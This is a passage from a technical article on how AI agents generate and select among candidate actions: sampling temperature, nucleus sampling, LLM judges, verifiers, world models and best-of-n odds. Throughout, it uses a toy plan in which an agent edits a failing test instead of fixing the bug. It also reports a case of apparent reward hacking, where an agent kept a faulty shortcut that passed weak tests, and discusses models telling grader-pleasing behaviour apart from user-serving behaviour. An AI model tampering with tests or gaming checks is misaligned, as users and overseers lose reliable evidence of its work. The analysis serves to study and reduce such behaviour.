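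The most direct test is to compare the agent with people. Several experienced people write the next step for each of a few dozen histories from the agent's own logs. The agent then generates perhaps thirty actions per history, with the prompt and sampling settings it will use in practice. The test compares the shares of every kind of plan, because agreement on the most common one proves little. A toy agent that always fixed the bug would match most programmers but would have lost the other four plans. Thirty draws are too few to show what the agent does rarely, and would miss plan E 97% of the time.

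If the developer has published the base model, you can run it on the same histories, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that it replies in the right format. If the finished model often proposes a plan that the base model rarely proposes, the plan probably comes from later training. In that case, the fact that both models learned from human text is not evidence that people would choose the plan.

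The tests should include tasks on which doing the right thing scores badly, such as one whose test contradicts the specification. On ordinary tasks, a model that follows the user and one that follows the grader may propose the same actions. Running each task under two descriptions of how the work will be graded can help tell these models apart. Proposals that change with the description depend on the grader. Unchanged proposals are weaker evidence that they don't, because a capable model may recognise the description as a test. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of prompts partly for this reason, and give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

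Run the comparison with reasoning switched on and off if the agent may use both, and repeat it whenever the provider updates the model.

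## Drawing several candidates: sampling settings, prompts and variety

The simplest way to get several candidates is to send the model the same prompt several times. If a plan has probability p on each draw, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the toy agent's plan E (change the test), p is 0.001, so coverage is 0.8% with eight draws and 63% with a thousand. Eight draws almost always include plan A (fix the bug). They include B (read more code) 94% of the time, C (rewrite the module) 49% and D (report that the test is wrong) 14%. On average, eight draws contain only 2.6 different plans.

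An agent needs about 0.69/p draws for an even chance of seeing a rare plan at least once, where p is the plan's probability on each draw. For plan E, that is 693 draws. The formula holds when p is fixed and the draws are independent, as they are when the prompt and settings are identical each time. An engineer can estimate p from the agent's logs.

### Coverage over a whole benchmark

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula gives only an upper bound on coverage. The invented RL-trained model in the previous section always solves 60 of its 100 problems and never solves the rest, so its coverage after ten attempts is 60%, but the formula would give 99.99%.

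In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The chance of success varied between issues. If it had been 15.9% for every issue, 27 attempts would have been enough to solve 99% of them. The Pythia family of small models solved none of the problems in CodeContests, a programming benchmark, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

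Recent agents show the same flattening after far fewer attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6-Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If every task had an 11 in 29 chance of being solved on each attempt, it would have solved about 18 within two attempts and 22 within three. With so few tasks, though, the small gain from the third attempt could be luck.

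Higher coverage is useful only if the selection method can identify the good candidate. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right location to click on a screen. At least one of eight samples was correct 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the single greedy answer. But choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points. When the greedy answer was wrong, correct locations often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

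### Temperature

A language model computes a score for each token. The sampler divides the scores by a number τ, called the *temperature*, and then turns them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising the probability each token would have at τ = 1 to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens more strongly, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

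If temperature acted on the toy agent's whole plans, it would change their probabilities like this:

| Plan | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix the bug | 78.8% | 60% | 43.7% |
| B: read more code | 19.7% | 30% | 30.9% |
| C: rewrite the module | 1.4% | 8% | 15.9% |
| D: report that the test is wrong | 0.08% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| E: change the test | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

At temperature 2, eight draws would include plan E 13% of the time.

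Temperature acts on one token at a time, so its effect on a plan depends on how the plan's low probability is spread across its tokens. Suppose plan E depends on a single token with probability 0.001, and the only alternative has probability 0.999. At temperature 2, plan E's probability rises to 3.1%. If plan E instead needs three tokens in a row, each with probability 0.1 against one alternative at 0.9, it starts at the same 0.1% but rises only to 1.6%.

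Lowering the temperature can make the most probable reply less likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling of tokens is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. For example, a model might begin its reply with "Fix" 40% of the time and always finish it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with "Read" and names one of three files with equal probability, so each of those replies has a probability of 20%. At temperature 0.5, "Read" becomes more likely because it is already the likelier first word, and the "Fix" reply falls from 40% to 31%. If temperature acted on whole replies, "Fix" would rise to 57% because it is the most probable complete reply.

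High temperatures also produce more nonsense, because a vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.9998 and 200,000 others share the remainder equally, sampling at temperature 2 picks one of the others 86% of the time. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on agents playing TextWorld, a set of text games about cooking. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 39.4% of the maximum score at temperature 0, 14.3% at temperature 1 and 0% at 1.5. Qwen-2.5 7B's score fell less, from 27.7% at temperature 0 to 21.8% at 1.5.

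### Nucleus sampling

*Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. The sampler gives every token outside the nucleus a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of those inside it to sum to one.

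If each of the toy agent's plans were a single token, a threshold of 0.95 would keep A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.98, and remove D and E, so plan E would never appear. A threshold of 0.99 would keep D but still remove E.

In longer texts, a rare plan can still be sampled if none of its individual tokens is very rare. A threshold of 0.95 removes a token with probability 0.001 when the alternative has 0.999, but it keeps a token with probability 0.1 when the alternative has 0.9. Plan E therefore keeps its full 0.1% probability if it requires three tokens with probability 0.1 each, but it is never sampled if it depends on a single token with probability 0.001.

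When a sampler uses both temperature and nucleus sampling, their order affects which tokens it can draw. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), the sampler picks the nucleus from the model's original probabilities and then applies the temperature within it. Some libraries apply the temperature first, which can let much of the tail of unlikely tokens into the nucleus when the temperature is high.

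In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) drew four or eight candidate actions per turn, using a temperature of 1.0 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. They found that drawing two candidates gave results very similar to drawing one.

Not every model accepts these settings. OpenRouter (2026), a service that provides access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow them either. With such models, an engineer who wants more variety than repeating the same prompt gives has to change the prompt or add another model.

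### When repeated draws give the same action

Independent draws produce varied actions only when the model gives meaningful probability to more than one, and often it doesn't. *State-OPD* (2026) sampled 16 replies to the same history at every step of 64 games in ALFWorld, the simulated household, played by the small model Qwen3-4B. At 44.3% of the steps, the 16 replies contained only one distinct valid action. Keeping the original reasoning and resampling only the action raised that share to 88.5%. A scaffold should therefore resample the reasoning along with the action. Some of this repetition is harmless, since a step may have only one sensible action.

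The model tended to produce more distinct actions at steps where its token probabilities were flatter. A scaffold with access to those probabilities could draw extra samples only at those steps.

Models lose variety in meaning as well as wording during training. *BODHI* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks concentrated more on a few meanings than models trained by distillation did.

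Some agents repeat themselves even when the situation changes. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for an object in simulated homes, with a different room layout and target location in each run. Only 21% of the action sequences were distinct. Their method raised this to 50%. With it, the agent estimates the probability that the object is in each place, updates these estimates after every observation, and looks where a search should be most informative.

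The figure of 0.21 suggests that the agent followed a habitual route instead of responding to what it found. It doesn't measure the variety of repeated draws from one prompt, because the layouts differed. Fine-tuning on expert searches did not remove the habit. When the homes resembled those in training but the objects had moved, the fine-tuned agent followed a room order from its training in 84.5% of searches.

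### Asking for a list of options

A scaffold can prompt the model once for eight different options instead of drawing eight times. The model then sees the earlier options as it writes each new one and can avoid repeating them. Tree of Thoughts uses independent draws for some tasks and lists for others.

The coverage formula doesn't apply to lists. Suppose the toy agent lists plans without repetition, choosing each from those that remain in proportion to their probabilities. A list of four includes plan E about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for four independent draws, and a list of five always includes it. Asking for different options can therefore bring in unusual plans, good or bad, much sooner than repeated draws would. A plan's frequency in lists is also a poor guide to how often the model would propose it when not asked for alternatives.

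*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to get several solutions to school mathematics problems: independent draws, a list in one reply, and successive requests that each showed the model its earlier solutions. Variety was measured as the share of distinct arithmetic steps among all the steps in a set of solutions. For Qwen3-8B, this was 35% with independent draws, 64% with a list and 80% with successive requests, while average accuracy stayed at about 90%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, however, fell from 94% to 73% with successive requests.

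More variety did not increase coverage. For all five models, independent draws were the most likely to include at least one correct answer. The lists were at a disadvantage because they contained only about two to four usable solutions, compared with nearly five for the independent draws. Shorter sets also tend to score higher on this measure of variety. The separate requests produced sets of roughly the same size as the independent draws but were also less likely to include a correct answer. These problems were easy, so there was little to gain from a second approach. A list should be more useful when the model's usual approach is wrong and it can produce another.

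In one variant, the prompt also asks for a probability beside each option. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did no better overall than asking for all the answers without probabilities. With 50 answers to simple questions, it raised the coverage of possible answers for Llama 8B from 88.6% to 89.8%, but lowered it for GPT-4o from 89.8% to 84.3%.

### Lists in a working agent

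In DORA Explorer, a method proposed by Gurjar and colleagues, the model first decides at each step whether to act greedily or explore. To explore, it lists 20 possible actions in one reply, and the scaffold discards any that the agent has already tried after the same observation. The scaffold then scores the remaining actions, favouring those whose tokens have high and even probabilities, and draws one at random, with better-scoring actions more likely.

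On TextWorld, this raised Qwen-2.5 7B's average score from 31.4% of the maximum with ReAct to 45.4%. Scores include partial progress, so these are not success rates. With the same method, Llama-3.1 8B repeated an action after the same observation 185 times across the ten TextWorld tasks, compared with more than 600 times under each of the other prompting methods.

The gains were not universal. In Jericho, a collection of long text adventures written by people, ReAct did better with three of the four models, though all the scores were very low.

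Variety alone lowered performance on TextWorld. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 15.3% when the scaffold picked uniformly at random from the same kind of list, compared with 29.2% when the model generated one action at a time. None of these comparisons applied the same scoring to 20 independent draws, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using a list.

### Changing the prompt or the model

A scaffold can also vary the prompt between draws. *PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) uses language models to invent heuristics for problems such as route planning. To prevent the models from repeatedly proposing similar heuristics, it adds a random exploratory phrase to half of the prompts at first and a quarter by the end. It also shuffles the earlier heuristics in the prompt, because models tend to favour whatever comes first.

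*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a more direct approach. The model writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then carries it out in a second call at the default temperature. This suits agents because the randomness affects the choice of plan more than the exact command, where one odd token can cause an error.

Varying the prompt doesn't always help. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), extra instructions about how to behave raised the share of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter base model solved within 256 attempts from 51.2% to 54.4%, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. More than a fifth of the larger model's replies already exceeded the length limit, so it may have needed a higher limit rather than new ideas.

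Using a second model helps most when it often proposes something that the first rarely does. Suppose the toy agent's generator proposes plan D on 1.9% of draws and a second model proposes it on 20%. Eight draws from the generator include D 14% of the time, but four draws from each model include it 62% of the time. The same calculation applies to using two prompts with one model.

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With 15 models, some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

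*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing a pool of models by weighing each model's accuracy against how much its errors overlap with the others'. Its method picked two OpenAI models first, then Qwen3-235B, which ranked only fifth in accuracy but came from a different family. Another method that favored difference more strongly added several weak models, and its pool did worse.

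## Scoring candidates before they are executed

After the generator produces several candidate actions, the selector has to rank them, usually before anyone knows their effects. It can run each candidate in a copy of the environment and test the result, apply a model trained to score actions, prompt a general language model to judge the candidates, or use a model to predict each action's result and then score the prediction.

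The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking. Suppose the toy agent has sampled plans A (fix the bug), B (read more code) and E (change the test). A selector that executes each plan and then runs the tests will give the top score to E, and to A if the fix works, but zero to B, even if reading more code is the sensible first step. A judge that has the user's request in its prompt may rank B first and E last.

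### What each method needs

Executable tests give the most direct evidence. They work well for a finished patch, but a single step such as opening a file usually has no test. Running a candidate also changes the environment, so the scaffold has to copy the environment first or restore it afterwards, which is often difficult outside benchmarks.

A trained scorer can rate candidate actions without executing them. A *value function* estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from a given point, and a *process reward model* scores an individual step. Training either one requires examples of both good and bad steps, but collections of demonstrations often contain only successes.

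Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, had OpenAI's o3 rewrite successful runs of simulated household robots to include realistic mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the verifier, to explain whether an action was correct and answer yes or no. At each step, the agent drew 16 candidate actions, the verifier judged each one five times, and the agent executed the action with the most yes answers. On the LangR benchmark, the agent succeeded on 65% of tasks without a verifier, 64% with the 3B model before this training, and 71% with the trained verifier.

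According to o3, ten sampled actions included at least one correct one 89% of the time, so the main problem was that the untrained verifier failed to pick it out. The 96 model calls per step raised the delay only from three seconds to eight, because most of them ran in parallel.

Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier that received only the proposed action and the generator's reasoning about it, without the camera image. It did equally well on LangR, which suggests that the verifier relied heavily on the generator's description of the scene. If so, it would be a poor check on a generator that described the scene wrongly.

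A general language model used as a judge requires no tests or training, so it is the easiest scorer to add to an agent. Its results depend on how the scaffold presents the candidates.

### Scoring one, two or all candidates at a time

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, compare three ways of presenting them.

In *pointwise* scoring, each prompt contains one candidate, and the judge returns a number. Eight candidates take eight calls, which can run in parallel. Scoring this way is difficult because the judge has to place very different actions on one scale without seeing the alternatives. For example, it may give 6 out of 10 to reading more code, even when another candidate is a correct fix.

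*Listwise* scoring puts all the candidates in one prompt and has the judge pick the best. It takes a single call, but the judge has to distinguish and compare eight actions in one reply.

*Pairwise* scoring compares two candidates at a time. Each call requires an easier judgement, but n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for eight candidates. The agent that Kang and colleagues studied typically takes about 21 steps per task. With eight candidates at each step, a full run would need about 21 listwise calls, 168 pointwise calls or 588 pairwise calls.

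A tournament can reduce the number of pairs to compare. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which evens out any position bias in the judge. The scaffold then compares the leaders with each other and with every remaining candidate. For 20 candidates and four leaders, this takes at most 90 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

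With eight candidates, the saving is small. Twenty-two pairs include at least one of the four leaders, and up to three of the neighbour comparisons are between non-leaders, so the pairwise runs in Mid-Harness used 22 to 25 comparisons per step when all eight candidates were different. The scaffold dropped duplicate commands before scoring and skipped the judge if only one remained.

Kang and colleagues gave decisive wins more weight when combining the comparisons. The judge scores both candidates from 1 to 10, and the weight of the comparison is the difference between the two scores divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. A candidate's final score is its wins' share of the total weight. For example, a candidate that wins one comparison 9–2 and loses another 5–6 has a win of weight 7/9 and a loss of weight 1/9, so its final score is 7/8.

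### Eight candidate commands at every step

Kang and colleagues tested these methods on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks in areas such as software engineering, data processing and security. The generator was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for such tasks. At each step it produced several commands from the same history, a judge selected one, and an unchanged scaffold executed it. The judge's prompt included the task, the history and the candidate commands, but not the generator's reasoning.

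Each agent attempted 98 tasks three times. Without selection, TMAX-9B succeeded on 50.00% of attempts. The table gives its pass@1 with four and eight candidates.

| How the scaffold selected the command | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First command that parsed correctly | not reported | 49.66% |
| TMAX-9B as judge, listwise | 49.32% | 51.02% |
| TMAX-9B as judge, pointwise | 52.72% | 52.38% |
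| TMAX-9B as judge, pairwise | 54.42% | 54.76% |
| TMAX-9B trained on Sol's judgements, pairwise | 55.44% | 57.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, listwise | 64.63% | 68.03% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, as the judge, TMAX-9B's single-attempt success rate rose from 50.00% to 68.03%. Sol could only choose among commands that TMAX-9B had written, so TMAX-9B must already have been generating the better ones. The result is close to the 69.39% of tasks that TMAX-9B solved at least once in three attempts without selection.

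The result is more useful as a measure of how much a weak selector wastes than as evidence that the combination is the best use of Sol. An engineer with the budget to call Sol at every step might do better still by having it write the commands too.

Drawing eight candidates instead of four did little for the weaker judges. It raised pass@1 by at most 1.7 percentage points when TMAX-9B was the judge, and slightly lowered it with pointwise scoring. With Sol as the judge, the gain was 3.4 points. The control in the first row also shows that the gains didn't come from avoiding malformed commands.

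The smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement over no selection is −0.68 to +10.20 percentage points for pairwise scoring by the untrained TMAX-9B, and +1.36 to +12.93 for the trained judge. The ranking of listwise, pointwise and pairwise scoring is therefore only suggestive, but the advantage of the strong judge is too large to attribute to chance.

The trained judge was distilled from Sol. Sol compared about 117,000 pairs of commands from TMAX-9B's runs on other tasks, and a copy of TMAX-9B learned to reproduce Sol's reasoning, scores and preferences. The generator didn't change. Training closed only a little of the gap to Sol, but the agent no longer needs to call Sol when it runs.

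### The price of a comparison

Pairwise scoring was expensive. With eight candidates, the untrained judge generated about 600 tokens per run in listwise mode, 7,000 in pointwise mode and 125,700 in pairwise mode. At the market price of a similar 9B model, a complete run with pairwise scoring cost about $0.17 with the untrained judge and $0.21 with the trained one.

Kang and colleagues also tried a judge that wrote only the letter A or B, with no reasoning, and used the probabilities of the two letters as the score. With eight candidates, omitting the reasoning raised pass@1 to 56.12% for the untrained judge and 59.18% for the trained one, and cut the cost of a run by 21% and 24%, respectively. The saving was modest because the judge still had to process the history for every comparison. Omitting the reasoning gave worse results with four candidates and with 4B and 27B models, so it isn't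 a safe default.

More judging can even make results worse. When the trained judge answered each comparison five times instead of once, it wrote five times as many tokens and pass@1 fell from 57.14% to 53.40%. Some of that drop may be chance, but it is a reason to test a judge that uses more tokens before adopting it.

### What the judges got wrong

To study the remaining errors, Kang and colleagues compared the 9B judges with Sol on stored candidates from 21 further tasks. The untrained judge's top candidate matched Sol's at 39% of steps, and the trained judge's at 58%. Agreement was lower later in a run. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reviewed the disagreements and classified the untrained judge as clearly wrong in 3,328 cases and the trained judge in 1,810. Both counts rely on model judgments because nobody had labelled the correct commands.

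Of the trained judge's clear errors, 67.4% concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. In one case, the task was to leave a web server running. One candidate would kill every process whose command line contained the server's port and then start the server. Its own command line also contained the port, so it could kill itself before starting the server. The trained judge scored this candidate 7 and an alternative that would have started the server 5. Sol scored them 2 and 9, respectively.

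In another case, the judge rejected C code for using `'a' + s1` instead of `s1 + 'a'`, although the two are equivalent.

Some errors may come from the judge's instruction to favour candidates that change the state of the task over those that only gather information. This instruction helps when an agent keeps rereading the same files, but it disadvantages plans like B (read more code) and D (report that the test is wrong). In a run with a 27B model, one of the task's written rules contradicted its worked example. Two of the eight candidates would have investigated the conflict. The judge preferred a candidate that rewrote the solution to follow the example, scoring it 8–3 and 6–2 against them, and the finished program failed the hidden test of that rule.

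The generator had proposed looking into the problem, but the scoring instructions probably helped keep the agent from executing that plan. Anyone who wants an agent to raise doubts about its task should check the judge's prompt as well as the generator's.

Kang and colleagues also caution that better selection makes an agent more likely to complete its task but does not necessarily make its commands safe. They recommend still restricting the agent's permissions and requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

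### When the scores are almost equal

A judge that answers with a whole number often gives two candidates the same score. In one comparison that Kwok and colleagues repeated 100 times, a judge using a scale of 1 to 5 gave a correct and an incorrect attempt the same score 88 times. In a larger set of comparisons, 26.7% were ties.

Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the number. Suppose a judge gives one candidate a 5 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45, while for another the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Both candidates receive a 5 if the scaffold takes the most probable score. The average scores are 4.55 and 4.75, so the second candidate wins. In general, the score is

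expected score = Σ p(v) × v

where p(v) is the probability that the judge gives score v. In the example with 88 ties, this put the correct attempt ahead 69 times out of 100, and 77 times with a 20-point scale. Breaking the original ties at random would have given about 56. The method needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer, although Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

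Finer scores don't add information about the candidates, and the incorrect attempt still won 23 times. Averaging repeated judgements reduces random variation, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. Splitting the question into three parts (whether the attempt meets the specification, produces the right output and avoids errors) helped a little more. Scoring one part alone identified the better attempt in 75% to 76% of comparisons, and averaging all three did so in 78.3%.

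*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart such scores are. The study used Kwok and colleagues' method to score five finished attempts at each of 36 command-line tasks. Some of the attempts were successful and some were not. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and second-best score on a task was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was under 0.02.

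A small gap between the top two scores does no harm if both attempts are correct, or if the correct one scores higher. But the selector picked a successful attempt on only 24 of the 36 tasks, so in many of the close cases it picked a failed one. The judge in this test, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave its scores as text. An earlier version that used token probabilities from a different model had picked successful attempts on about 28.

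### Verifiers that gather evidence

Unlike these judges, which all work from a written record, Sun and colleagues' verifier can inspect files and run programs in the environment that an attempt left behind. One model call writes a list of requirements from the task description and information about the starting state. It doesn't see the agent's own account, so the agent can't redefine success as whatever it achieved. Other calls look for gaps in the list, propose a check for each requirement, run the checks and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, ranging from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes or can't be run doesn't count in the attempt's favour.

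With the same underlying model, this verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for the scores. The comparison somewhat favors the verifier, because several attempts can tie for the top verdict and a task counted as a success if any of them had succeeded. A selector that had to submit one of the tied attempts would sometimes choose a failure.

In two of the six misses, the verifier approved a failed attempt after relying on files the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

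The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. One task was to write a fast program that calculates a property of small matrices. The agent's program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails on some inputs with very large and very small entries. The benchmark's two correctness tests both used the same random matrices, and its speed test did not check the answers, so the program received full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed.

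Sun and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. It could also be an ordinary edge-case bug, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test had reported a failure. Either way, passing an executable test is weak evidence if the test is not thorough.

The same approach could help with single actions. A verifier that ran the self-killing command in a disposable copy of the environment would have had a good chance of detecting that the server never started. The main obstacle is time. When Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to a working agent, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. Part of the improvement came from sending the agent back to correct its mistakes, which selection alone doesn't do.

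### Predicting what an action will do

If an action is too slow to try or can't be undone, a model can predict its result instead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys these *text world models*, which take the current state and a proposed action and return a description of the next state, such as the new web page or the terminal output. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts each result, and a scoring rule selects the action with the best predicted result.

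One system in the survey predicts a test report for each candidate patch and runs the real tests only on the most promising one. If every predicted result looks poor, another system gives the generator the reasons and has it generate new actions. This did better than ranking alone on a set of web tasks. The selector can therefore add to the agent's plans as well as remove some.

Prediction accuracy depends heavily on the environment. Li and colleagues report that models trained on records of simple text worlds, such as the simulated household ALFWorld, predict about 99% of single steps correctly. Accuracy is much lower for an open-ended environment such as an online shop, and errors accumulate when a model uses its own predictions to predict several steps ahead.

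An action's result is harder to predict when others are acting at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them together. The result of a move therefore depends on orders the agent hasn't seen. A trained 8-billion-parameter model predicted the exact next board 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given just the agent's own.

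Ni and colleagues then used a smaller trained model to select moves. In each round of movement, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, the model predicted the board after each one, and the agent played the set with the best predicted position. When the model had the other players' actual orders, the agent captured more centres as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, it did almost as well as an agent that scored candidates using the game's real rules.

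Selection gained almost nothing without the other players' orders. When Ni and colleagues raised the number of candidates to as many as 32, the selected move's predicted gain kept growing, but its gain on the real board did not.

Longer plans showed a similar gap. Plans made inside a world model without the opponents' orders succeeded 82.8% of the time in the model's predictions and 41.2% in the real game. An agent that planned in the real game succeeded 65.0% of the time. Some of the difference between the two real-game results arose because the imagined plans were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to the real board, but that doesn't explain why the model predicted about twice the actual success rate.

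### The winner's curse

The growing gap between predicted and real gains is an example of the *winner's curse*. Candidates reach the top partly because they are good and partly because their scores are too high, so the winning score tends to be an overestimate even if the scores are right on average.

Suppose the toy agent has written several versions of the bug fix, each with a 60% chance of working. A scorer estimates that chance, but each estimate is equally likely to be 20 percentage points too high or too low, independently of the others. Each score is therefore 80% or 40%, with an average of 60%. The selector picks a version with the highest score.

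With two candidates, at least one scores 80% three quarters of the time, so the average winning score is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. With n candidates, the chance that they all score 40% is 1/2ⁿ, which gives:

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Real chance that the winner works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 60% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 60% |

The same thing happens when the candidates differ in quality. Let vᵢ be the real value of candidate i and Sᵢ its score, and suppose each score is right on average. Then

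E[highest Sᵢ] ≥ highest vᵢ ≥ E[value of the winner]

The highest score is never below the best candidate's score, which on average equals that candidate's real value. The selected candidate can't be better than the best one. So the winning score is too high on average, unless the errors are too small to matter.

So far selection has only wasted effort, but it does damage when the generator's usual choice is better than the alternatives. Suppose the usual fix has a 70% chance of working, seven less likely fixes have a 60% chance each, and the scoring errors are the same as before. Half the time, the usual fix scores 90% and wins. The other half, it scores 50% and almost always loses to an alternative that scores 80%. The selected fix has an average score of about 85% but works only about 65% of the time, compared with 70% if the usual fix were always executed.

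Something like this may have happened in Diplomacy, where the candidates were the playing program's preferred orders plus random variations on its play. The variations were probably worse on average, and each extra candidate made it more likely that the world model would overrate a poor move.

Scoring the winner a second time gives a fairer estimate if the new errors are independent of the first. In the table above, the second score would average 60% no matter how many candidates there were. But a second score from the same judge often contains the same error, and a Diplomacy model scoring a move again still doesn't have the opponents' orders. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of orders the opponents might give instead of a single guess.

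A scaffold can also keep the generator's usual choice unless an alternative outscores it by more than the scorer's errors could explain. In the last example, errors alone can put two equally good fixes 40 points apart, and no alternative outscores the usual fix by more than 30, so the scaffold would keep the usual fix and succeed 70% of the time. To measure these errors, an engineer should compare scores with real results for randomly chosen candidates, because the scorer's errors on the top-scoring candidates are not typical.

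## Keeping the best of n: what selection does to the odds of each plan

Under best-of-n selection, a plan's chance of execution depends on how often the generator proposes it, where the selector ranks it, and how large n is. If the ranking is fixed, a short formula gives the exact chance.

### The odds after selection

Suppose the draws are independent and the selector never gives two plans the same score. For any plan, let F be the probability that a single draw is either that plan or one ranked below it, and let G be the probability that the draw is strictly below it. All n draws fall at or below the plan with probability Fⁿ, and all fall strictly below it with probability Gⁿ. The plan wins when all the draws are at or below it but not all are strictly below it, so

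chance of execution = Fⁿ − Gⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a generator with finitely many possible replies, no two of which have the same score.

Suppose the toy agent's selector relies heavily on test results and ranks the plans E, A, C, B, D from best to worst. For plan A (fix the bug), F is 0.999 and G is 0.399. With eight draws, the chance that the selector picks A is 0.999⁸ − 0.399⁸, or 99.14%.

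| Plan, best-ranked first | 1 draw | 8 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: change the test | 0.1% | 0.80% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| A: fix the bug | 60% | 99.14% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| C: rewrite the module | 8% | 0.05% | about 0 | about 0 |
| B: read more code | 30% | 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
| D: report that the test is wrong | 1.9% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

With eight draws, the agent almost always executes the best-ranked of its common plans, because E, which the selector ranks highest, seldom appears among the candidates. With a thousand draws, E usually appears at least once, and the selector chooses it whenever it does.

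### At most n times as likely

No selector can make a plan more than n times as likely as the generator made it. The selector can execute a plan only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If each draw produces the plan with probability p, the expected number of copies among the candidates is np, and the chance of at least one copy can't exceed the expected number. Therefore

chance of execution ≤ np

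Best-of-n executes a given plan with probability at most np, where p is the probability that a single draw produces it. This holds however the selector works, even if it has ties, chooses at random or compares candidates with each other. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as p is the same for each. The bound also covers groups of plans. If the plans that tamper with tests have a combined probability of 0.1% per draw, best-of-8 executes one of them at most 0.8% of the time.

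Selection has no comparable limit on how far it can reduce a plan's chance. A plan that the selector always ranks last is chosen only if all n draws produce it, which has probability pⁿ. If the toy agent's selector ranked E last, eight draws would cut E's chance from 0.001 to 10⁻²⁴. If it ranked A last instead, A's chance would fall from 60% to 1.7%.

A figure like 10⁻²⁴ holds only if the selector never makes a mistake, so nobody should take reassurance from it about a real agent. If the selector wrongly put E first in one out of a hundred decisions where E was a candidate, E's chance would be about 0.008%. That is a useful reduction from 0.1%, but it is still about twenty orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻²⁴.

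### How far the distribution moves

Researchers often summarise the effect of selection with the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the distribution after selection and the generator's own. If selection changes a plan's probability from p to q, the divergence is

KL = Σ q × log(q / p)

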